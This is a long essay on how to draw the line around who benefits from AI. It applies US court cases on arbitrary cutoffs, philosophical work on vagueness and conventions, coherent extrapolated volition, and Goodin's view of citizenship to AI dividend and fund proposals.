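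The fear of replacement in the essay is a reasonable response to a theory that only adds up happiness, but it isn't an objection to including digital minds in some other way. A society could forbid cruelty to them, limit how many anyone may create, and guarantee humans enough resources for good lives before sharing out the rest. As Williams's story about the aliens illustrates, a human can refuse to be replaced without first refuting the utilitarian's sums. But this is a right of self-defence, so it doesn't permit anyone to torture a digital mind that threatens no one.

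AI Frontiers recommends a theory called *Eigenism*, under which people give more weight to the well-being of those more closely connected to them. This fits how parents feel about their children. But as a rule for sharing the benefits of AI, it would let Americans discount the herder in South Sudan, with whom most of them have no connection. A man in Ohio who talks to the same chatbot every night might also be more closely connected to it than to the herder. If the chatbot had feelings, Eigenism could require him to put its well-being ahead of the herder's.

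## Whether "some line must be drawn" is an answer

Every boundary leaves somebody just outside it, such as the baby born ten minutes after the list closes, the nurse with a green card or the pig. People who can't explain what is special about their line often reply that they don't need to, because some line must be drawn and any line will look arbitrary to those close to it. American judges have argued about this reply for about a century, and their cases help show when it works.

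### Three cases about lines

In the 1920s Kentucky taxed people who entered mortgages in its public records. The tax was 20 cents per $100 of debt if the loan ran for five years or more, and nothing if it was shorter. The Louisville Gas & Electric Company wanted to record a mortgage securing $18,805,000 of 30-year bonds, so its tax was $37,610. It had little choice but to record the mortgage, because Kentucky law let creditors and unsuspecting buyers disregard unrecorded ones. The company paid under protest and sued, arguing that the tax denied it the equal protection of the laws.

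In *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected a state tax on recording loans that exempted those due in less than 60 months. Justice George Sutherland wrote for them that two loans might be alike in every way except that one fell due in 60 months and the other in 59. The state could charge more for recording a longer loan, but it couldn't tax one borrower and exempt the other entirely.

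The classic statement of the reply that some line must be drawn is a dissent by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. He wrote that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, so somebody has to fix a point between them. The point looks arbitrary by itself, because it could almost as well be a little to one side. But since a point is necessary and logic can't fix it exactly, he argued, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

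Besides arguing that some line must be drawn, Holmes defended Kentucky's choice to draw it by the length of a loan. He argued that large bond issues differ from the small loans that needy people take out against their houses, and that a loan's length was a rough sign of which kind it was. Justice Louis Brandeis, also dissenting, listed similar laws that the Court had upheld, including one that required mine owners to provide a washroom only if at least 20 workers asked for it.

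The majority had a good answer to Holmes, which was that Kentucky didn't need a sudden jump in the tax. If the state had charged the gas company the same $37,610 but made the tax proportional to the length of the loan, it would have come to about $104 for each month of the loan. A 60-month loan of that size would then have cost about $104 more to record than a 59-month loan, instead of $37,610 more under the actual law.

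Holmes's reasoning was more successful in later cases about benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976) concerned Medicare Part B, which insures people aged 65 and over against doctors' bills. Resident citizens could enroll at 65, but non-citizens also had to be permanent residents who had lived in the United States continuously for five years. The plaintiffs, Diaz, Clara and Espinosa, had all arrived in 1971. Diaz and Clara were Cuban refugees without permanent residence, while Espinosa was a permanent resident who failed only the five-year test. At the hearing, a lawyer explained that members paid $6.70 a month, the government matched this, and the fund paid 80% of covered expenses.

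The justices upheld the rule unanimously. They were willing to assume that five years was longer than the program's finances required, and that people who just missed out suffered needlessly. But Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "some line is essential" and that any line would have some harsh and apparently arbitrary results. A challenger therefore had to offer a principle that would rule out Congress's line but allow a different one, and these three had not.

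As in Holmes's dissent, the need to draw a line was only part of the argument. Stevens gave most weight to the presumption that people who passed the test had "a greater affinity with the United States". The lower court had found such reasons less persuasive, pointing out that non-citizens paid federal taxes like everyone else and had no representation in Congress.

Stevens also wrote that an immigrant's claim may grow stronger as her ties to the country do. The rule didn't follow this idea very closely, since it gave Espinosa no benefit until she had lived in the country for five years, and then the full benefit. Congress could have phased in the government's half of the cost by adding $1.34 a month for each year of residence. After three years, Espinosa would have paid $9.38 a month for the insurance, compared with $13.40 at full price and $6.70 for a citizen.

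Four years later the justices extended this reply. Before 1974, people who had worked both on the railroads and elsewhere could draw two pensions that together paid more than one pension for the same number of years. In an example from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Railroad Retirement Board v. Fritz* (1980), 20 years in one system earns $500 a month, while ten years in each earns $300 from each, or $600 in total. The extra payments threatened to bankrupt the railroad pension system by 1981, so Congress stopped workers from earning them in future.

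Congress let people who had already retired keep the extra pension. Among those who had qualified but not yet retired, it protected anyone who had 25 years on the railroads, had done some railroad work in 1974, or had another recent connection with the industry. Gerhard Fritz represented workers with 10 to 25 years' service who had left too early to be protected and who lost about $88 a month on average. A man who had worked on the railroads for 24 years and left in 1970 could lose his extra pension, while a man with ten years' service kept his if he had worked a single day in 1974.

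Seven justices upheld this. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six of them, quoted *Diaz* on the need to put people with almost equal claims on different sides of a line. He thought Congress could reasonably have guessed that recent workers were more likely to be career railroaders.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, denied that this was a "line-drawing" case. He argued that Congress had singled people out by whether they had worked in one particular year, instead of choosing a point on a sensible scale such as length of service. Working in that year had no bearing on what they had contributed, what the law had promised them or what they needed. He also cited the trial court's finding that union negotiators had traded away the former workers' benefits to get more for current members. When Representative John Dingell remarked at a hearing on the bill that "somebody has to get it in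 the neck on this", the railroads' chief negotiator assured him that everyone would win.

Brennan had the better argument. The threat of bankruptcy explained why somebody had to lose money, but not why it should be Fritz. Congress could have cut everybody's extra pension by the same percentage.

These rulings are also weaker evidence of fairness than they look. The judges were deciding whether to overrule a legislature, and Rehnquist quoted an earlier opinion that the Court's concern was "with power, not with wisdom". A judge may have to leave a clumsy rule alone, but that doesn't excuse a legislator who is still writing the rule from improving it.

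### What the reply proves

The sound part of Holmes's argument is that a line isn't faulty just because another line within the acceptable range would have worked as well. Suppose any voting age from 16 to 21 would serve its purpose, and legislators have to choose one number. If they choose 18, a 17-year-old can correctly complain that 17 would have worked just as well. But the same complaint could be made about any number in the range, so if it were enough to defeat 18, legislators would have to choose a number when none was acceptable.

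The reply that some line must be drawn works only if the feature is relevant, the number is within the reasonable range, and a single cut-off is unavoidable. If the voting age were 45, a 40-year-old woman could object that 45 is far outside the range. If people could vote only once they were 1.6 metres tall, a short woman could object to using height at all. Telling her that a height limit has to be set somewhere would not answer her objection, because it addresses only where the limit is set.

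The range of reasonable cutoffs is itself vague at the ends. Nobody can say for certain whether 15 is a reasonable voting age, so the argument is safest for numbers near the middle.

The test in *Diaz* requires a challenger to supply a principle for a different line, which is too demanding outside a courtroom. A patient can know that a dose is too high without knowing the right one. But the test does work against critics who would object equally to every possible line. Because they object to having any line, they need to show that people could manage without one.

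Most disputes about who should benefit from AI are about what a boundary should be based on, not where on a scale it should fall. Saying that the line has to go somewhere explains why OpenAI's fund for "every citizen" needs a rule, but not why the rule should be citizenship. The programmer in Nairobi can agree that the fund needs a rule and propose "everyone now alive". The argument is more useful for defending details of these plans, such as the $200 million threshold in Sanders's bill, or how likely an animal must be to have feelings before an AI counts its interests.

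### Sider's case against avoidable cliffs

The best argument against unnecessary lines comes from the philosophy of religion. In *Hell and Vagueness*, Sider (2002) criticises the doctrine that everyone ends up in either heaven or hell. On the version he attacks, heaven is far better than hell, some people go to each, and God controls the rule that decides who goes where. He adds a principle he calls the *proportionality of justice*, which forbids "very unequal treatment of persons who are very similar in relevant respects".

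Sider argues that the doctrine must violate this principle. Suppose God judged people by how many obscenities they had uttered. If people's totals covered every number, someone in heaven and someone in hell would differ by a single obscenity. More serious standards have the same problem. Kindness comes in degrees, and even sincere faith has borderline cases, such as the drunkard who repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday. Whatever the standard, two nearly identical people would spend eternity in very different places, so Sider concludes that a just God would not divide people into two groups.

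Sider accepts that human institutions often have an excuse for drawing arbitrary lines. College admissions officers, for example, have incomplete information and a limited number of places. God lacks this excuse because he knows everything and presumably has unlimited room. The excuse therefore depends on how limited the decision-maker's information and resources are. The manager of an AI fund, who has exact records and can divide money to the cent, has less of an excuse than a college does. A superintelligence that could provide plenty for everyone would have even less.

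Making a boundary precise doesn't justify it either. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover, so that losing one particular hair makes a man bald. Sider replies that even if they are right, the man has no more reason to regret losing that hair than the one he lost the day before. Similarly, we can use a clock to establish which of two babies was born in 2025, but this doesn't show that the difference matters.

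Almeida (2008), in *On Vague Eschatology*, points out that refusing to have any cut-off would be just as monstrous as having one. If people who differ only slightly must always share the same fate, then when one person goes to hell, so does the next, and so on until everyone is there. That is true, but Sider objects to having only two outcomes, and with more of them, people who differ slightly could be treated slightly differently.

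Almeida's main reply is that two people can be nearly alike and still differ in a way that matters, as when one is definitely beyond saving and the other is only a borderline case. Similarly, if a drug works only in the early stages of an infection, a doctor may rightly give it to one patient and not to another who is slightly sicker. Corabi (2011), in *Eschatological Cutoffs*, suspects that Almeida and Sider are addressing different questions, since Almeida's God judges people by whether they can still be redeemed, and Sider's by what they deserve. Almeida's reply defends cut-offs at points where something important changes, but few cut-offs in AI funds are at such points.

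Dougherty and Poston (2008), in *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice*, question whether anyone is really near the line between heaven and hell, since God could have created a world with a gap there that humans can't see. They compare God to a person who hands out medicine by a rule that gets every actual case right. That person does nothing wrong, even if the rule would fail in some imaginary case. Regulators can similarly put a threshold where no actual company is close to it. Corabi objects that people on either side of a gap might be only moderately different, while standard Christianity makes heaven infinitely better than hell. A gap helps only if the people on either side differ enough to match the difference in how they are treated.

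Another defence is based on generosity. In the Gospel of Matthew, a landowner pays men who worked for one hour the same wage as men who worked all day, and asks whether he isn't free to do as he likes with his own money. A believer could say that God owes nobody heaven and so may give it only to some. Sider answers that landowners have limited funds, and that arbitrariness is much harder to accept in choosing whom to rescue from agony than in handing out bonuses. So the defence is strongest for modest gifts of the giver's own money.

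Dougherty and Poston also note that strict proportionality would condemn lotteries, which seem harmless when the prize can't be shared. They are right, and the principle needs an exception for such cases. If two similar patients need the same kidney, a fair official can give them equal chances of getting it, even though only one of them will.

Adding a third destination would not satisfy Sider's principle. Joaquin (2019), in *Hell, Heaven, Neither, or Both*, argues that theories which give up the two-way afterlife may face a "revenge" version of the puzzle. Similarly, a fund that pays $0, $500 or $1,000 replaces one gap of $1,000 with two gaps of $500. Ten equal steps would reduce each gap to $100, and the unfairness fades only as the steps become small.

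### Two girls born ten minutes apart

American investment accounts for children are an example. Under a tax law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, parents can open a "Trump Account" for a child who has a Social Security number, up to the end of the calendar year before the one in which she turns 18. The Treasury adds $1,000 if the child is a US citizen born from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2028.

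Suppose one girl is born in Ohio five minutes before midnight on 31 December 2024, and another is born in the same hospital ten minutes later. Only the younger girl gets a $1,000 deposit. If it grows by 5% a year after inflation, the gap between them will be about $2,400 when they are 18. Michael and Susan Dell have promised $250 to many children who were born too early for the deposit and live in areas without very high incomes, which would narrow the gap for some families.

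In November 2026 SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised shares to the same accounts. The gift is partly a stake in AI, because SpaceX had bought Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, earlier that year. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* describes the gift as going to every child in the country. But Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* that SpaceX will give one share to each "active" account and Musk will match it.

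Those two descriptions could cover very different numbers of children. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, puts the total at $18 billion, and Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*, values the two shares at about $255 a child. Dividing $18 billion by $255 gives roughly 70 million children, which is nearly every child in America. But Tronco reports that SpaceX hasn't said whether unclaimed accounts will count. If they don't, children will get the shares only if their parents have done the paperwork, and children have even less control over that than adults have over their citizenship.

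If both Ohio families have active accounts, the older girl will have $255 and the younger one $1,255. Both girls get the same amount from the SpaceX gift, though it also has an abrupt cutoff at its age limit.

Musk can use the landowner's defence for the shares he gives from his own holdings. The defence is weaker for the other half because SpaceX will issue new shares, which dilutes its existing investors' stakes, as Lin (2026) explains in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*. Lin adds that Musk can't transfer his matching shares until June 2027. The Treasury can't use the defence at all because it is spending public money.

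The range argument partly defends the dates Congress chose. Congress set up the $1,000 deposit as a pilot program, which has to start and end sometime, and the start of 2025 was about as good as the start of 2024 or 2026. But both girls were six months old when Trump signed the law. The Treasury also has neither of the admissions officer's excuses, because it knows exactly when each girl was born and can divide $1,000 however it likes.

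Sharp cut-offs also give people a reason to change which side they fall on. In 2004 the Australian government announced that it would pay A$3,000 for each baby born from 1 July. The economists Joshua Gans and Andrew Leigh estimated that more than 1,000 births were moved to qualify. No American parent could do this for the January 2025 cut-off, because Congress passed the law after that date. But a woman due on 3 January 2029 will have a reason to ask her doctor for an earlier delivery, because her child would receive $1,000 if born before the new year.

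### A taper, a lottery and a payment to everyone

Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year. If all those born in the four years qualify and their parents claim the money, the deposits will cost about $14.4 billion. Congress could spend that sum in several other ways.

| Design | What the two girls get | Largest gap between near neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule | $0 and $1,000 | $1,000 |
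| Year-long taper at each end | $501 and $504 | About $3 |
| Lottery among all children | A one-in-five chance of $1,000 each | $1,000 after the draw |
| Yearly payment to all children | About $206 each over four years | $51 |

With a taper, a child born on 1 July 2024 would get nothing, and the payment would rise by $2.74 for each day after that until it reached $1,000 for children born a year later. It would fall in the same way from July 2028. The total would stay about the same, because children born shortly before 2025 would gain what those born shortly after it lost. But Congress has already promised the later-born children $1,000, and breaking that promise would repeat what it did to Fritz. It could keep the promise by starting the first taper in January 2024 and the last one in January 2029. This would cost an extra $3.6 billion, or 25%, and the older girl would get $997.

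A daily taper would be cheap to run, since the Treasury needs every child's date of birth anyway. Its main drawback is that it is harder to explain than "Children born from 2025 to 2028 get $1,000." Parents would need a calculator to work out the amount, and more of them would call in confused. Monthly steps of $83 would be easier to explain and would still remove more than 90% of the cliff.

Tapers based on income cost more. Officials have to check what people earn. And if a government gradually withdraws a $1,000 AI dividend as a person's income rises by $10,000, the person loses ten cents of each extra dollar, as they would under a 10% tax. Spreading the withdrawal over $20,000 would halve that rate but pay more money to people who need it less.

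A **lottery** among all 70 million children would give each a one-in-five chance of $1,000. The girls would have equal prospects, but one might still end up with $1,000 and the other with nothing. Most families would probably prefer a guaranteed $206. The draw would also have to be visibly fair, which is difficult. In 1969 American officials drew birth dates to set the order of the Vietnam draft, but they mixed the capsules badly, and men born late in the year were more likely to be called early. A computer could do better, though parents whose children lost would want some way to check it. Lotteries are more useful for things that officials can't divide, such as scarce doses of a new treatment. Officials can also taper the odds, so that a patient just short of the medical standard has a slightly smaller chance instead of none.

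A **smaller payment to everyone** would give each child about $51 a year for four years. The girls would get the same, and a child who was born the day after a payment, or turned 18 the day before one, would miss only $51. The rule would also be the easiest to explain. But the Treasury would have to run 70 million accounts instead of 14.4 million. If each cost $5 a year, the total would be $350 million a year, nearly a tenth of what it paid out. Newborns would also lose most of the early sum meant to grow throughout their childhood. Giving all 70 million children $1,000 would avoid this but cost $70 billion.

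If Congress wants to help newborns in particular, the taper is the best of these options. It removes almost all of the unfairness between the two girls and costs at most a quarter more. Its complexity is a nuisance, but officials could reduce it with monthly steps. If Congress wants to give every child a stake, the yearly payment fits better, and Musk's promise of shares "every year" already has roughly that form.

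None of these designs helps a Brazilian toddler who lives in Houston on a green card. She can have an account, and perhaps the SpaceX shares, but not the $1,000, because she isn't a citizen. Congress could phase in her payment by years of residence, as it could have done for Espinosa. However, in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the Supreme Court struck down an Alaskan dividend that rose with each year of residence. A phase-in would also give nothing to a toddler in Nairobi, who has no years of American residence.

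## Boundaries as conventions

Another defence of arbitrary boundaries is that having everyone follow the same rule sometimes matters more than which rule it is. British drivers are safer because they all keep left, even if nobody can prove that left is better than right. If the boundary around who benefits from AI is a rule of this kind, agreeing on one could matter more than finding the best one.

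### What makes a rule a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such rules in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats his framework as the received view. Lewis began with *coordination problems*, in which each person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do, and more than one combination of choices would work. If a phone call drops, both people want it restored, but one has to ring back while the other waits. Campers looking for firewood need to go in different directions, and it hardly matters who goes where. Drivers on a winding road need to keep to the same side.

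A combination of choices is an *equilibrium* if nobody could have done better by changing only their own choice. Lewis noted that an equilibrium isn't necessarily good, because everyone in it might be better off if several of them had acted differently together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if these five things are true, and everyone in the group knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on:

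1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. If all but one person conform, everyone wants the last person to conform too.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have had the same support if people had been following it instead.

Every convention is arbitrary, because a rule counts as a convention only if another rule could have worked. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left also works, and Sweden's drivers all switched from left to right on a Sunday morning in September 1967. Eating isn't a convention, even though everybody does it, because people have no alternative.

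This sort of arbitrariness is harmless. A Swedish driver has no grievance if officials can't explain what is special about the right, because she wants to drive on whichever side others use, and either would suit her about equally well. She would have no grievance even if she somewhat preferred the left. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet at one of three places. Meeting at the best place is worth 1.5 to each of them, and meeting at the others is worth 1.2 or 1. Meeting at any of the three is an equilibrium, because anyone who goes elsewhere alone meets nobody. So a convention can be somewhat worse for everybody than an alternative and still give each person a good reason to follow it.

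A convention can also be much worse for people outside the group that follows it. In another of Lewis's examples, a few large companies keep their prices close to each other's because undercutting would start a price war. Their customers would prefer a price war, but their preferences don't count under the definition because they don't set the prices. So when someone calls a boundary a harmless convention, it is worth asking who takes part in the convention and whether it harms anyone else.

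### Property and focal points

Lewis described his theory as similar to that of David Hume, who had used the idea to explain property in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume thought people leave each other's goods alone because each sees that this is in his interest as long as the others do the same. They don't have to promise anything, just as two men rowing a boat fall into a rhythm without discussing it. Everyone gains from stable possession, regardless of who possesses what.

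People also need rules about who owns what to begin with, and Hume thought these depended largely on the imagination. In his example, two groups of Greek colonists heard of a deserted city, and each sent a messenger to claim it. The two men raced, and the slower one, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear, which stuck in the city gate before his rival arrived. The colonists agreed that the city should belong to whichever group took possession first, but they disputed whether the spear counted. Hume thought reason couldn't settle the question.

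Property also shows how a stable rule can favour some people over others. Suppose two farmers want a field worth $2,000, and a fight would leave each of them $1,000 worse off. If the farmer who already holds the field always fights for it and the other always gives way, neither can gain by changing his behaviour. The newcomer gets nothing, which is better than losing $1,000, but a landless man may follow this rule all his life without ever getting a field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar analysis by the economist Robert Sugden. It explains that the rule doesn't meet Lewis's definition of a convention, because the holder would rather other holders gave way than defended their fields as he does.

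When several rules would work, people need some way to settle on one. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, where they would win if their partner named the same side, and 36 out of 42 said heads. When he asked where they would try to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't arranged a place, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without communicating is called a *focal point*, or Schelling point.

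The people he asked about New York lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and their trains arrived at Grand Central. Tourists from Japan might have chosen the Empire State Building. Which option stands out depends on who is choosing, so the obvious boundary could be "everyone alive" to philosophers on an internet forum and "our citizens" to presidents.

### A circle around everyone alive

The fullest argument for treating the boundary around who benefits from AI as a convention comes from defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI acts on what people would agree on wanting after reflection. Its designers have to decide whose wishes the AI starts from, and Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over this decision. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Anyone else may advise the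 programmers on what to do about Dennis, but the programmers will delete the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Because advisers can't propose themselves, they have to propose a general policy, and they probably won't choose one that gives Dennis the world.

This test rules out the crudest kinds of favouritism, but some biased rules pass it. "The country that builds the AI should get the benefits" names no one, yet an American could propose it in 2026 with a fair idea of which country that would be. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether several well-meaning projects would still have something to fight over.

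Arbital gives a reason to expect people to settle on counting everybody. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her wishes and Bob wants it to follow his. To win Carol's support, Alice has to persuade her that Alice's wishes, after long reflection, would be closer to Carol's than Bob's would. This is hard to do while nobody knows what the AI would find. So all three have a reason to agree on including everyone, and to set up checks on whoever eventually builds the AI.

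"Everyone" still needs a definition. The physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, arguably has as good a claim to be counted as anyone now alive, and the statistician I. J. Good, who died in 2009, contributed to AI. Arbital leaves them out because "the people who are still alive" is a simple "Schelling circle" that includes everyone in the current political process. It argues that the AI can add the dead later if the living would want that, and that Szilard can't object if it doesn't. It also leaves out intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, partly because they aren't here to protest or withdraw their support either. Yudkowsky likewise left it to the living to decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

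The appeal to political support is meant to stop the parity argument from limiting the beneficiaries to the developers, because other people can resist being left out. If a laboratory in San Francisco announced that its AI would serve only its own staff, the government might seize it, suppliers might stop selling it chips, and rival laboratories would have a new reason to hurry. Chimpanzees can't resist in any of these ways, so the developers have a reason to include all living humans that doesn't apply to other animals.

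A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* considers fanatics whose wishes could spoil the result for everyone. The commenter thinks these wishes are objectively bad, but warns that once designers start excluding people, it becomes harder for people to agree on what the AI should aim at.

Arbital includes babies, remote tribes, and any people frozen after death whom doctors could one day revive, even though none of them can resist being left out. Besides kindness, it gives two practical reasons: their relatives might take offence if they were excluded, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

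Most babies are protected because excluding them would offend their relatives, but that reason doesn't cover a tribe that has no contact with anyone else. Simplicity is a better reason to include everyone alive. Including only those who could cause trouble would require a test, and people would fight over whether a prisoner or a woman in a coma passes it. Including everyone is easier, and it takes little from the rest, since children under five are only about 8% of humanity. Including farm animals would take far more from the people already inside the boundary. The frozen patients are an odd addition, though, because the law regards them as dead, and including them makes the boundary somewhat less simple, which weakens the reason for choosing it.

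The political reason for including everyone doesn't apply in Arbital's "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90% of people would want to own slaves. The page considers whether the AI's builders might still hand control to everyone because the 90% could otherwise withdraw their support. It rejects this reason because in the example the 90% were neither supporting the project nor permitting it. By the same logic, a company with such a large lead that nobody could stop it would have no political reason to include anyone else. It would have only a moral reason, which Yudkowsky also gives, that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" and don't deserve a bigger vote than other people. That is a good reason, but it is about fairness and doesn't depend on any convention.

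### Whether one circle stands out

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that any boundary is a strong Schelling point, meaning one that stands out enough to end the argument. One person might want to give equal weight to everyone alive, while another might want to include every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. A rich woman might prefer weights that follow people's present influence. A traditionalist might count every human who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thought people could reasonably argue for any of these.

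These choices would greatly change how much weight different groups get. India has about 18% of the world's people but produces only about 4% of its economic output, while the United States has about 4% of the people and produces a quarter of the output. If output is a rough measure of influence, India would prefer weighting by population and the United States would prefer weighting by output. If the AI gave equal weight to everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 117 billion people, those alive today would together have about 7% of the total.

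The commenter also argued that the aim of avoiding conflict counts against equal weights. The natural way to prevent conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have nothing to gain by breaking the agreement. Equal weights would instead strip almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator of most of their influence, and these are the people best able to wreck a plan they dislike. So if the case for including everybody is that they could cause trouble, those who could cause more trouble seem entitled to more weight.

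The commenter then imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to behave decently. The dictator could divide all resources equally among living people or leave them where they are, but some people would justifiably object either way.

One possible answer is that AI will make everybody so rich that the exact weights won't matter. The commenter accepted this for people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about how the rest of the world goes. If one woman wants to end the suffering of wild animals everywhere and another wants every wilderness left alone, no amount of wealth will satisfy both.

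Someone replying on the page pointed to newly added sections, including the one on powerless people, but predicted that they wouldn't satisfy the commenter. The sections explain why a baby should be included, but not why a billionaire should accept the same weight as the baby.

Equal weights have a practical advantage, because inspectors could check fairly easily whether an AI's instructions count each person once. Weights based on influence would require a figure for every person on Earth, and a great many people would dispute theirs. Schelling also found that when people had to divide $100 into two piles and match a stranger's division, most made the piles equal. Equal division is therefore a strong focal point, but everybody in his experiment already knew that there were two piles. Focal points are a good argument for giving each member of the beneficiary set *D* a weight of 1/|*D*|, but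 a much weaker one for any particular *D*.

### A game with two players and billions of bystanders

Suppose two powers, such as the United States and China, are each building a very capable AI and must decide whom it will benefit. Each can choose "our citizens", meaning the citizens of both powers, or "everyone alive". If they choose the same group, they can sign a treaty and inspect each other's systems. If they choose different groups, the treaty fails and they race. The table gives the first power's payoff and then the second's.

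| | Second power chooses "our citizens" | Second power chooses "everyone alive" |
|---|---|---|
| **First power chooses "our citizens"** | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **First power chooses "everyone alive"** | 2, 2 | 9, 9 |

People in the rest of the world get 0 if both powers choose "our citizens" and 8 if both choose "everyone alive".

Both circles are equilibria. If the second power chooses "our citizens", the first gets 10 by matching it and 2 by doing anything else. If the second chooses "everyone alive", the first gets 9 by matching it and 2 otherwise. Either circle could become a convention in Lewis's sense, because each power would want the other to keep to it and knows that the alternative would also have worked.

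This reasoning doesn't depend on the outsiders' payoffs. If they lost 1,000 points by being excluded, instead of getting 0, "our citizens" would be just as stable. In an equilibrium, no player wants to change their own move, and the programmer in Nairobi has no move. The stability of the narrow circle is therefore no evidence that it is fair to her. The same is true of the wide circle, which would be just as stable if it gave her nothing.

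A focal point could still help her. If the powers can't communicate, the first should choose "everyone alive" if it thinks the chance that the second will do so is greater than *q*, where

9*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 8/15, or about 53%. With no idea what the other will do, each power would choose "our citizens", which is worth 6 points on average against 5.5. But if "everyone alive" stood out even slightly, each power's confidence that the other would choose it could rise above 53%, and the outsiders would get their 8 points. Governments can also talk to each other, and the two powers would soon notice that they both prefer 10 points to 9.

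The outsiders' position improves if they can retaliate for being excluded. Suppose that when both powers exclude them, they can reduce each power's payoff by *c* points, perhaps by refusing to sell it chips or minerals. Each power then gets 10 − *c* points from "our citizens". If *c* is more than 1, both powers would be better off including everyone. But neither gains by switching alone unless *c* is more than 8, because a power that switches by itself gets only 2 points. If *c* is 5, for example, both could keep excluding outsiders and get 5 points each, even though they would get 9 each if they switched together, as Swedish drivers did.

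Taiwan and the Netherlands have this kind of leverage because they help make chips. The herder in South Sudan has nothing that either power needs, so the two powers could buy off the Taiwanese and the Dutch and still leave him out. The need for political support is a reason to include him only if the powers find it simpler to include everyone than to choose among the outsiders.

### Citizenship as an assignment of duties

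The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, also treats citizenship as largely conventional, but he thinks it should serve people on both sides of a border. In his view, everyone has general duties to everyone else, and borders are a way of dividing up the work of fulfilling them.

Goodin starts by pointing out that international law sometimes requires a state to treat foreigners better than its own people, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that countries always owe their own people more. A state may draft its citizens and tax what they earn abroad, but it may not do either to foreigners living abroad. It may let a factory's fumes harm its own people but not people across the border. When Goodin was writing, American law capped the liability of a nuclear plant's operator at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down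 and contaminated Canada, he argued, international law would not have let the United States apply that cap to Canadians. He concludes that shared nationality can't be what ultimately matters.

Goodin's own explanation begins with the example of a swimmer drowning while hundreds of people watch from the beach. If they all plunged in, they would get in each other's way and several might drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the duty to rescue the swimmer falls on her. The town may have chosen her because she swims well, but in Goodin's view her special duty comes from the appointment. The other people have a duty to the swimmer too, and they usually fulfil it best by staying out of the lifeguard's way.

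If a hospital has 20 doctors, each patient does better with one doctor who knows the case than with a twentieth of every doctor's attention. Goodin thinks states have the same relationship to their citizens. Kenya is responsible for Kenyans and Canada for Canadians because people are better off with a particular protector than with a small fraction of everybody's concern. He accepts that these assignments mostly come from historical accident and convention, so critics are right that birthplace is arbitrary. But that alone doesn't give people grounds for complaint, just as a patient has none merely because a receptionist assigned her doctor alphabetically.

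A patient would have a complaint if her assigned doctor had no medicine. Similarly, Goodin argues that if borders exist to carry out everyone's general duties, each state must have enough resources to look after the people assigned to it. If some have too little, others should help them or the borders should change. David Miller objected that the present system assigns the badly off to look after one another, and the well off to do the same. Goodin agreed that this is a criticism of existing borders and that his own theory supports it.

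Goodin's theory also covers people whom no state protects. Suppose a clerical error leaves a seriously ill patient off every doctor's list. The doctors can't all ignore him as somebody else's patient, because he hasn't been assigned to any of them. In the same way, Goodin says, refugees and stateless people become the "residual responsibility" of all states together. No particular state has to take in a particular refugee, but it is wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people whom no state represents.

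Goodin acknowledges that assigning responsibility has risks. Onlookers may stand by while a lifeguard bungles a rescue because they think it is her job, so the system needs rules about who steps in when she fails. These rules can seem to demand too much. If a rich Swede knows the welfare state will feed her children, perhaps she should send all their food to starving children in Africa. Goodin replies that her main duty is to press her government to help, not to do everything herself. He thinks the present system has so many failures that it is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to give priority to compatriots.

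This is a better defence of a citizens-only AI fund than the claim that Americans matter more to America, but the 2026 proposals don't meet its conditions. The American government could justify paying dividends only to Americans if other governments could do something comparable for their own people. Kenya can tax the subscriptions that AI companies sell there, but it can't take half the stock of a company in San Francisco. South Sudan can do even less. On Goodin's reasoning, the countries where AI companies are based would have to share some of the stock, revenue or technology before they could fairly tell everyone else to ask their own governments.

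Even if every country had a well-funded scheme for its own citizens, some people would get nothing. The UN refugee agency counts more than four million stateless people. Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya, about a million of whom live in camps in Bangladesh. A girl born in one of those camps could fall outside every country's AI fund, although no country had decided to exclude her. A common fund for stateless people would fill this gap, and it would cost each country very little because they are such a small share of the world's population.

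Goodin's defence also assumes that the world has many protectors. If one superintelligence controlled most of the world's resources, other governments might be unable to protect anyone without its help. Its owners then couldn't justify using it to protect only their own compatriots by saying that other governments should look after theirs, just as a town that employed the only lifeguard on the coast couldn't justify telling her to rescue only its own residents.

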